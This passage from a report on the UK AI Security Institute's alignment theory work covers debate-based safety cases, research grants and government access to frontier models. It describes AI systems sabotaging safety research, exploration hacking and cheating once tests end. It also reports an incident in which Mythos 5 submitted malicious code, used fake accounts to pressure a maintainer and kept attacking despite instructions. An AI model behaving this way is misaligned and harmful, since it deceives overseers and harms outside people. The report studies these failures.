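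The company resets the data centre partly to stop the agent from planning across runs. But copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages. If every copy follows the rule "cheat only when the question is whether a new model is safe", the errors will be concentrated in the papers on that question. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of coordination could defeat their argument.

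An additional safeguard was a "checker", a version of the model trained to debate the finished paper. The company would run several of these debates and use the paper only if it passed them all. This would catch errors that a debate sometimes misses. It would do little about an error that human judges always overlook, because each debate would end in the same wrong verdict.

A harmful paper might also contain nothing false. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good ways to design an experiment, and one leaves a weakness that the agent could exploit later. The agent could choose that design every time without giving a wrong answer. AISI proposed research on "unexploitable search", methods that force a model to choose at random among acceptable solutions. The harmful design would then come up only about once in 1,000 choices. Researchers would still need a way to make a model choose randomly when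 it has a reason not to.

Another proposed remedy is eliciting bad contexts, which means searching for inputs that would make a model misbehave. An assistant might answer honestly in every test but lie about the plant once an inspection deadline has passed. If the developer found that condition, it could add similar cases to the training data before anyone relied on the assistant. The same search might reveal exploration hacking, if a debater performs much better in some contexts than in others.

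There are far too many possible inputs to search one by one, so researchers hope white-box methods can narrow the search. AISI suggested using singular learning theory to ask which change in the training data would produce a particular change in behaviour.

Buhl and colleagues hoped that such methods would eventually extend the argument to high-stakes settings. A company could also hold debates about several proposed actions before the system carried out any of them. Buhl and colleagues also suggested that people may be less likely to overlook the most serious errors. That would help with honest mistakes, but a hostile system would look for serious errors that people do overlook.

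### Objections from safety engineering

British industry has used safety cases since 1965, when the nuclear industry formally adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York, argues that AI safety researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues objected mainly that most AI safety cases assess whether a finished model is safe to deploy, while an engineering safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. They gave the example of aviation, where a system is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. They feared that developers who left the safety case until the end would produce "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already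 made.

They also found problems in how AI researchers construct their arguments. One of the institute's earlier templates, about cyber attacks, attached evidence directly to a claim without an argument for why the evidence was sufficient. If AI safety cases depart this far from established practice, the success of safety cases in other industries is no longer a good reason to trust them.

The debate sketch answers part of the criticism. Its central evidence concerns how the company trains the system, and Buhl and colleagues described it as the first such sketch to rely mainly on theory about training instead of test results. But it starts with a pretrained model and doesn't address whether the company should have trained that model differently. It identifies three dangers (research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre) but works through only research sabotage.

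Feakins and colleagues thought organisational culture probably matters more as systems become more capable. For instance, staff at the example company would have to reset the data centre after every run, keep the agent offline and reject any paper that failed a debate. A manager with a release date to meet might be tempted to make an exception, which no theorem about debate would cover.

Buhl and colleagues called their argument "not strong with current techniques". In their diagram of the full safety case, they left the evidence boxes empty for the claims that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium and that small errors in a debate won't change its conclusion.

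## Bringing mathematicians and computer scientists into alignment

Filling the gaps in the debate sketch would take expertise that few people in AI safety had. The alignment team hired some theorists, wrote out problems for people in other fields, and ran a fund that paid some of those people to work on alignment.

### Whom the team wanted to hire

In mid-2025, the institute advertised for someone to manage the alignment team's researchers. According to UK AISI's *Research Manager*, the team included complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and machine-learning scientists. The manager would help recruit more researchers, often by approaching particular experts, and would also recommend outside projects for funding and supervise them.

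The post paid between £105,000 and £145,000. Pay in the top grade consisted of a civil service salary of £68,770 and a technical allowance of £76,230. The institute could consider applicants of any nationality, but recruits had to pass a security check.

Edmund Lau, who wrote up Irving's conference keynote, had worked on the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution a neural network has found. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of problems for outside researchers, cites this work and suggests using the measure to follow what happens during training.

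The job notice did not mention cognitive scientists, although debate depends on human judges. The institute looked for cognitive scientists outside its own staff. In the keynote, Irving said that AI companies were trying to automate human feedback, but their researchers still spot-checked the data and the models' answers. Human biases therefore still affect training, and he thought cognitive scientists should study how they do.

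### Problems written for other fields

Irving argued in the keynote that scientists want well-posed problems, so alignment researchers should state their problems in the language of each discipline. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* also recommends explaining what each mathematical version of a problem captures and what it misses.

By August 2025 the institute had published such lists for several disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. It chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Many of the problems concern debate, and the institute said this was largely because of what its own teams and collaborators had worked on.

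One problem in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that, under certain assumptions, an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do gets the best guarantee by paying the worker a fixed share of the profit.

Suppose the worker gets half the profit, and the employer knows of one option that makes £100 in profit and costs the worker £20 in effort. That option is worth £30 to the worker. The worker will choose another option only if it is worth at least as much to them, which means it must make at least £60 in profit. The employer therefore keeps at least £30, whatever else the worker might do.

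The guarantee fails if the worker can do severe damage. Suppose there is a shortcut that takes no effort. Nine times out of ten it makes £100, and one time in ten it causes a £1,000 accident. If pay can't fall below zero, the shortcut is worth £45 to the worker on average, so the worker takes it. The employer's average result is

0.9 × £50 − 0.1 × £1,000 = −£55

An AI system may have harmful options that nobody foresaw. The institute therefore asked economists to find the best arrangement when lowering the chance of harm also makes the system less useful. The economists could begin without knowing how a neural network works, but someone would later have to translate "pay" into a real training reward.

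Another problem concerns advice from someone whose interests differ from the listener's. In most economic models, the adviser's aims are fixed, but developers can retrain an AI system after seeing its advice. A system that knows this may give whatever advice protects its aims from change. The institute asked how this would alter a debate.

The learning theory list separates established problems from questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work. One established problem is finding out which training algorithms make a model more likely to become helpful and which make it more likely to become deceptive. One new question is how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints during further training, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate.

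### A conference for newcomers

In August 2025, Irving invited users of the proof-checking language Lean to apply to attend an invitation-only conference in London that October. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, software verification and the mathematics of how networks learn, including people who had never worked on safety. When one Lean user asked, "Why complexity theory?", he linked to the institute's list of complexity problems.

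In his keynote on 28 October, Irving described several ways to study a model's internals, each based on ideas from a different field. Computational mechanics tracks the geometry of a model's internal representations. Singular learning theory relates a model's internals to its training data. Other researchers were adapting field theory from physics, or trying to define when parts of a computation can be treated as independent.

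He didn't know which of these would work, and thought several might be needed together. He wanted the institute to show researchers on each part how their work fitted with the rest.

The invitation had singled out the work of Timaeus, Sequent's future co-founder, which applies algebraic geometry to the way networks learn.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

When the Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies could receive venture capital.

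Grants started at £50,000. The institute's Challenge Fund, which had opened that March for research on problems such as misuse and cyber attacks, offered up to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

Two of the seven advisers who guided the Alignment Project's research focus were theoretical computer scientists. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, helped invent interactive proofs, which are closely related to debate. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. In a statement published by UK AISI, Goldwasser called provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because AI is an attractive target for attackers. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University thought such guarantees suited a problem where any solution must withstand optimisation pressure, the tendency of training to find whatever earns reward.

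UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage process. Applicants first outlined their project in up to 500 words, with short statements about deliverables and budget. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Sponsors were not on the panel that assessed the final versions.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects from eight countries, or about one in 13 applications. The published timetable allowed one week for shortlisting, so reviewers would have had to assess more than 110 applications a day to keep to it.

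By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders had also joined.

Some of the grant terms suited experiments better than theory. The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly. It paid most grants monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. Mathematicians can't schedule a proof the way experimenters can schedule a dataset, and those new to alignment may need months just to learn the field. The money could support a PhD student for only part of a four-year doctorate.

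A project also had to be "actionable", with clear and tangible outputs, but theoretical work could qualify because research papers counted. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits. The fund was therefore less committed to theory than the alignment team's own programme.

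Supervision also took up staff time. The institute expected research sponsors to hold monthly calls with most projects. If each call and its preparation took half a day, 60 projects would need 30 working days a month, which is more than a single full-time researcher could provide.

### What the grantees are studying

Two of the grantees, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, had written some of the research the institute cited in its list of economics problems. They and their colleagues are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and what trade-offs this creates. They are also studying "memory design", since developers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets.

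A simple case shows why forgetting might help. Suppose a model gains one point each time it cheats in real use and loses five each time it cheats in a test. If it can't tell the two apart, cheating raises its expected score only when fewer than one interaction in six is a test. If the model remembers that testing always ends after the first hundred interactions, it can behave well for those hundred and then cheat without penalty. The developer could prevent this by hiding or erasing the count.

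Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have a grant to study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. With most optimisers, training resembles a marble that loses energy to friction and settles in some valley, and nobody can reliably predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the marble keeps its energy. Its movement follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to calculate where it is likely to end up.

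Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a larger scale and with a change to the attention blocks in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They also want to find out whether they can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. Even a perfect forecast of where training will end would not help much without a way to tell which solutions are aligned.

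The statistician Bei Jiang received a Canadian grant for work on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model answers 3,000 test questions without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, they would need about three million questions.

Jiang plans to borrow methods from fields that deal with rare events. Flood engineers, for example, use records of smaller floods to estimate the size of a much larger one. This could work for an AI system whose minor errors resemble its major ones. It would be less useful for a model that behaves perfectly until a particular trigger appears, because there would be no smaller failures to learn from.

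Amii (2026), the Canadian institute where Jiang works, reported that her project would receive $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend it for a second year. Her colleague Linglong Kong received the same amount to test whether a statistical form of online training can correct models that learn to cheat.

These projects are too new to judge. About six months after the awards, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported the number of grants and their total value but no results.

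The share of the money that went to theory is also unclear. UK AISI named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields but did not say how much each received. Of the projects described above, only Bergemann and Morris's is clearly theoretical. The others develop mathematical or statistical ideas and test them on models. The institute chose its published examples to show the range of projects, so they can't support an estimate for all 60.

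Even a count of theory projects could overstate theory's share of the funding, because theorists may need less computing and fewer staff. Suppose half of the 60 projects were theoretical and cost £150,000 each, while the rest cost £750,000 each. The total would still be £27 million, but theory would receive only a sixth of it.

### A second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK government said that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI repeated this in March in *Our priority research areas*. By mid-August, it said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant schemes. It gave no reason for the change and published no dates, terms or priorities for another round.

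A one-off funding round fits the original plan badly. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and resubmit their proposals. More than 700 applications had failed, some presumably from the newcomers it wanted to attract. A mathematician who had spent a year learning about alignment would also want to know that more funding might follow.

### Precise answers to vague questions

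Some people doubted that specialists could do much while the central concepts remained vague. Irving accepted in the keynote that these concepts are "fuzzy". He briefly defined alignment as AI systems doing what humans want, but then asked which humans, on which subjects, and what "want" means.

One reader of the written version rejected the definition altogether, comparing an advanced AI system to a child who grows up and becomes independent. The reader thought people should aim for a good relationship with it instead of control over it. A theorem about how to make AI systems follow instructions would not help someone with that aim.

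Irving answered that many mathematical tools work whichever definition people choose. The debate theorems support him, because they hold whoever the judge is. The team's reply to the commenter who asked about systematic human error was similar, since it assumed only an unknown rate of error.

This approach works less well when the vague concept is part of what researchers want to prove. One question on the learning theory list concerns rules that debaters can use to check each other. The hypothesis is that each new rule excludes more false arguments than true ones, because true explanations are more consistent with one another.

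Suppose each rule removes half of the remaining false arguments and a tenth of the remaining true ones. After ten rules, about 0.1% of the false arguments and 35% of the true ones would be left. But before a mathematician could prove anything like this, someone would have to decide what counts as an argument and how to measure a set of them, and a different choice could reverse the result.

The three newcomers could correct the prover-estimator theorem by repairing its definition of stability, because the definition was mathematical and the proof depended on it. Specialists' help is limited, though, because no proof about the protocol could show whether most real questions have stable arguments.

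Specialists can therefore do useful work before the field agrees on its concepts, provided that their results don't depend on the unsettled ones. Carroll's problem meets this condition if someone can quantify the harm. Another question on the learning theory list, the search for a statistic that reveals hidden deceptive goals, doesn't meet it, because a statistic could fit one definition of "goal" perfectly and still fail on a model whose goals take another form.

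### Money from AI companies

Anthropic and AWS backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. These companies develop or sell the kinds of systems that the grantees study and the institute tests. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about 21% of the fund, enough for 12 average-sized grants.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company contributed. OpenAI thought that work on frontier models is often hard to do outside the companies that build them, but that those companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. If current methods stopped working, people would need ideas from researchers who had not relied on the same assumptions.

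OpenAI also said that its money did not influence the selection process. It paid for more projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, helped administer the grant. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage and that the final assessment panel would be independent of the research sponsors.

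But UK AISI had also allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's account is plausible because the company joined after the expert reviews, though its assurance covers only its own grant. Anthropic and AWS were already backers when the institute wrote those rules. Neither the guidance nor the February announcement states whether any funder used this right.

Conflicts of interest can also involve nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio was on the fund's advisory board when LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won a grant. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The advisers' published role was to guide the fund's direction and did not include choosing grants. However, UK AISI named Bengio as LawZero's founder without mentioning his advisory role or how it had handled the conflict.

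A company that funds theory could affect which questions researchers attempt, particularly if they hope for more money later. It can't change whether a proof is correct, since any competent mathematician can check the proof, but it might affect what researchers publish. UK AISI said it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funding source and the type of project.

Limits on publication would matter most for negative results. A proof that a company's training method can't produce honest models might be one of the fund's most useful findings and one of those the company would least want published. The published terms do not rule out delaying the release of such a proof.

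Close ties to companies also serve Irving's aim for the project, which was to bring academic ideas into AI companies and find out whether they worked there. Grantees own their inventions, but the project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. That could make it easier for a company to try a new method.

The institute has more at stake than most grantees because it relies on companies' goodwill to test their models. A company unhappy with a critical evaluation could withhold both its next model and its next contribution to the fund.

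## Whether a government has the model access this research needs

AI companies can withhold models from the institute because no law obliges them to share them. This matters for alignment research because a system becomes aligned or misaligned during training, and the companies own the training runs.

If a company used debate to train the assistant at the chemical plant, the institute could ask the finished assistant a thousand questions without learning whether its opponent in training had really tried to expose false answers. The theorems about debate depend on the opponent having done so, and the evidence would be in the company's training records.

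In 2026, several people criticised the institute's dependence on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision to skip the UK pre-release tests a "worrying precedent".

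These criticisms all concern tests before release, and none of the critics applied them to alignment theory. They are weaker there in one respect, because proving a theorem doesn't require a model, but stronger for research on whether training has worked, which needs much more than early access to a finished model.

### Agreements without legal force

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance, points out that the institute can't force a company to disclose anything, change a model before release or hold back a model the institute considers unsafe. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

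The institute relies on voluntary agreements instead. Its parent department, DSIT, has signed memoranda with three leading companies. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and some joint safety research. Neither of these two memoranda specifies any kind of model access.

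The third agreement is more definite. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. It lasts 36 months, until about December 2028, but doesn't define technical access. Like the other two, it is voluntary and not legally binding.

A research partnership came with it. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote on Google DeepMind's behalf that the company would share "proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial topics, monitoring models' written reasoning and studying the effects of AI on the economy. Isaac and Larter added a third, models that follow instructions correctly but harm their users' wellbeing, and neither list included debate.

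The companies' own government can also interfere with voluntary access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

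The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models became public later that month. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. When access returned in October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The agreement with Google DeepMind could face similar pressure, because it was signed by Google LLC of California.

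Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. That would let the institute keep testing a company's models even if the company changed its mind about allowing it. But a law that covered only finished models would not give alignment researchers the training records, and a model able to conceal its abilities might still pass the tests.

### Seven kinds of access

Testing a company's filters requires different access from studying how a model acquired its aims. The most detailed public accounts of the access the institute has received date from September 2025 and concern filter testing.

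OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some restrictions removed. It also switched off certain protections during tests and let the institute read the reasoning of the separate models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company shared internal documents, the live scores its filters assigned to each exchange, and versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

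Access later widened. The table combines these accounts with the agreements and two of the institute's 2026 studies.

| Kind of access | What it lets researchers do | What the institute has had |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Put questions to a model and read its answers | Models from all three companies, often before release |
| Queries with safeguards off | See what a model does without filters or refusals | OpenAI and Anthropic models, in 2025 and again in 2026 |
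| Reasoning traces | Read what a model writes while it works out an answer | Anthropic's models but not GPT-5 in an April 2026 study; models from both companies in a November study |
| Fine-tuning | Train a model further on chosen examples | None listed for closed models |
| Weights and activations | Examine the numbers set by training and the values they produce | None listed for closed models |
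| Training data and checkpoints | Trace a behaviour to particular examples or a stage of training | A pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5; unspecified "data" from Google DeepMind |
| Computing power | Run or train large models | "Substantial" resources, according to AISI, which gives no amount |

The companies may have shared more privately. Anthropic referred to a separate agreement with the institute, and researchers sometimes get access for a single project. But the gaps in the table are consistent with a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in 2026, which found that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

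OpenAI has offered some other outside testers more access than ordinary queries allow. In a general account of external testing, it said it had provided early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before training ends, and had let several organisations read its models' reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance. Testers can use early checkpoints to compare stages of training, but they still can't change the training or see the training data.

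### What the institute could and couldn't explain

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes the institute's tests for sabotage by AI research assistants. The researchers simulated an assistant working inside an AI company and gave it chances to do safety research badly on purpose. To make the setting realistic, they reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by recording the requests it sent to Anthropic. They took their examples of real use from the institute's own staff.

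The researchers found no sabotage in the four models they tested. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so they could have missed similar remarks in GPT-5's reasoning. They also warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

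The November study had better access and a real case of misconduct to explain. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

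*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have already done. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

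When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged with about four pieces of added evidence that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The reasoning traces helped the researchers see how Mythos 5 justified its actions. For example, it often took a file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a person who used Claude might well have the same file. The models tested considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model.

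Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's alignment training might carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They wrote that finding out "would require detailed information about the training process". Anthropic's researchers had that information when they traced much of Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested to one dataset.

The institute exchanged findings with Anthropic and arranged for METR to review the transcripts independently. Anthropic also published its own analysis. The institute's study included Mythos 5.1, the model it had missed in September. The researchers had full reasoning traces with the cyber filters switched off, which let them document the behaviour in detail but not establish its cause.

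### Which parts of the agenda the objection affects

Mathematicians can work on the debate theorems without access to any model. The three newcomers who corrected the prover-estimator theorem needed only the proof, as did the researchers who showed that long, fragile arguments remain a problem for every debate of this type. Research on human judges requires little more access. Carro and colleagues only needed to query an existing model for their debates.

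Training a model to debate is harder to do from outside the company that developed it. It requires fine-tuning, because the reward from each debate has to change the model's weights, and enough computing power for many rounds. Guan and Hou did this with small models whose weights are public, but their debaters never became skilled enough to test the theory. Kenton and colleagues got more informative results at Google DeepMind.

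In the safety case sketch for debate, the objection matters most for the claim that training has worked. A developer would need evidence that a model isn't avoiding well-rewarded behaviour, or exploration hacking, and the methods that Buhl and colleagues suggested need different kinds of access:

- The freezing test takes fine-tuning and computing power.
- The comparison with a trusted model's best answers takes queries and the reward rule used in training.
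- The prediction of reward from further exploration takes records of earlier training.
- The search of the weights takes white-box access.

An outside team could develop all four on its own model, but it would need a company's help to apply them to that company's new model. Only the comparison with a trusted model comes close to what the institute already has.

The institute also cannot establish that training continues to correct the model in use, since only the company can update its system. To check that a setting can tolerate the remaining errors, the institute would need information that white-box access would not provide: how the company's staff use the system, what it can reach, and how often they reset it.

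Another problem on AISI's list is how to ensure that a model's rare errors have no hidden structure that would turn them against its operators. This too is difficult to study through queries alone. If all the plant assistant's wrong answers concerned one valve, a tester who saw only its answers might never ask about that valve. Someone who could examine the model's activations might notice that it handles those questions differently, though nobody can yet do this reliably.

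### Open-weight models as a substitute

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune these models and examine their activations without permission from the company or its government. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a capability gap short enough for much alignment research to proceed on open models.

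AISI's own comparison of open and closed models covers only cyber skills. In it, two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

A delay of a few months matters little to a theory programme aimed at systems that don't exist yet. If a method for training models to debate works only on the newest models, it will probably not help with superhuman ones. Open models also suit the early stages of research, when scientists want to break a model on purpose or repeat an experiment many times, as in the study of models trained to resist further training.

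But two models with the same test scores can have learned different aims, because their developers may have used different data, rewards and safety training. If Anthropic's training left Mythos 5 less careful on long tasks than when answering direct questions, researchers might find a similar weakness in an open model, but they couldn't use that model to find the cause in Mythos 5. Developers who publish weights also often keep their training data and earlier checkpoints private.

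Cost also limits this research. A standard method of updating every weight in a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes. That would fill 200 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before the model processed any text. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by training a small set of added weights instead, but the result may not show what full training would do. The institute's cloud credits help grantees pay for computing, but not for training on the scale of a frontier model.

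AISI treats open models as a misuse risk because users can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and many other safeguards don't work once the weights are public. But its alignment researchers also benefit from open weights. If governments or companies restricted the release of weights for security reasons, outside researchers would lose their best substitute for access to closed models.

### Ideas that companies test themselves

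Researchers outside a company can develop a method and leave the company to test it. Google DeepMind supplied the models and computing power for its debate experiments, and Kenton and colleagues published the problems they found as well as the gains.

The company still chooses which ideas to try. A protocol that needs several updates to one debater for each update to the other could require much more computing power, which the company might prefer to spend on training a more capable model. It may also decide not to publish a failure. Outside theorists would then lack evidence about which of their assumptions were wrong, and others could spend months on the same idea.

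Companies also have security reasons to refuse deeper access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, held three workshops with 39 experts on how outside evaluators gain access to closed models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, there were no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking this access, so evaluators could keep it indefinitely after their work ended. The attack by Mythos 5 during the institute's own evaluation is another reason for caution.

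The institute could study a model while the weights stay with the company that owns it. It could send the company its code for the freezing test or the search of the weights, and the company could run the code on its own machines and return only the results. The institute's researchers could also work at the company's offices on locked-down computers. Both arrangements would reduce the risk of theft, but the institute would have to make sure that the company ran the right code on the right model.

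### A guarantee that only the company can check

Anyone can check a published proof, but a theorem about debate guarantees honest answers only if its conditions hold, and the company has most of the evidence about whether they do. Even a truthful report that the prover had earned an honest prover's reward would mean little without evidence that the estimator was well trained.

A guarantee of this kind would be a weak basis for a government's decisions. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times. AISI has argued that state-backed evaluators can also use national security information that others lack. But independence and security information are of little use if officials have to take the company's word for the most important evidence.

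Officials could still use the theory to decide what to ask for. Without it, they might ask a company whether its model was honest and receive good test scores. With a safety case based on debate, they could ask how often the judges were wrong, how much reward the frozen debater lost, and whether training had continued since release. A company's refusal to answer a precise question is also easier to explain to Parliament than a general complaint about access.

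Officials could check some of the answers by sampling. Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1% of the verdicts in its training debates were wrong. The institute could choose 300 debates at random from the full record and have experts review them. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of containing a wrong verdict. The institute could do this without the weights, but it would need to know that the record was complete. Sampling also wouldn't reveal any mistakes that the experts shared with the original judges.

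Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended that the institute work with ARIA to develop research programmes on underdeveloped security topics, such as AI verification, for which people in the industry had already sought public investment. If verification research produced reliable ways to confirm how a company had trained a model, a theorem about training would be much more useful to a government.

Companies would still have to cooperate. Legislation could require them to, and the government could also buy AI systems for sensitive work only from companies that let the institute inspect the relevant training evidence. This option remains available because the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI leave future procurement decisions open, and DSIT kept procurement separate from its agreement with Google DeepMind. The purchasing condition would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research,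 which is the setting in the debate sketch.

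## The founders' move to a nonprofit in 2026 and the work that stayed

In May 2026, Irving announced he was leaving the institute. By July he was running a nonprofit with former colleagues from the alignment team and a $160 million grant. The institute still does alignment research, but most of what it has published and advertised since then concerns tests of existing models and the risks they pose.

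### Why Irving joined and why he left

Irving said he joined the government in 2024 because safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, and too few technical people were helping society to coordinate. He thought many safety methods were promising if researchers had enough time, but companies were under constant pressure to put speed before caution. Safety work inside companies also made him uneasy because it sped up AI as well. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

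He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he had expected to set technical safety research aside and advise on policy when he joined. In his first few days he helped word the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made around a 2024 summit in South Korea. Safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advising at first. By the end, alignment took up about 20%, and he divided the rest among most of the institute's research teams. The government therefore lost a general scientific adviser as well as the head of a theory programme.

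Irving told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. He called working at the institute his favourite job so far, invited senior researchers to take it on after him, and stayed on as an adviser. He had found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived, though it became slightly more bureaucratic as it grew.

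None of this suggests that the strategy had failed or that officials had obstructed it. But praise from someone who still advises his old employer is not strong evidence that there were no problems, and Irving's family reasons for leaving don't explain why some of his colleagues left with him.

### From Sequent to Resolution

The new organisation launched in June as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Its founders included two of Irving's colleagues from the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who had co-written the safety case sketch for debate. Four other founders came from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution said that more researchers from the alignment team were joining but didn't say who or how many, so it is unclear how much of the team the institute lost.

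The nonprofit dropped its first name after about two weeks, because Irving and his colleagues discovered that a friend had launched a formal verification company called Sequent a month earlier. The new name refers to an algorithm for generating proofs in logic and to a technique in geometry that turns a shape with sharp points into a smooth one that is easier to analyse.

In July, Resolution announced a grant of $108 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Another $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. At $1.30 to the pound, the $108 million alone would be worth about £83 million, three times the value of the Alignment Project.

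Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, most in Berkeley and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. By September it had added a team for agent foundations, the attempt to build a general theory of minds that learn, change themselves and deal with other agents. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named five researchers, including himself, who would continue work in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit.

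### Several bets instead of one

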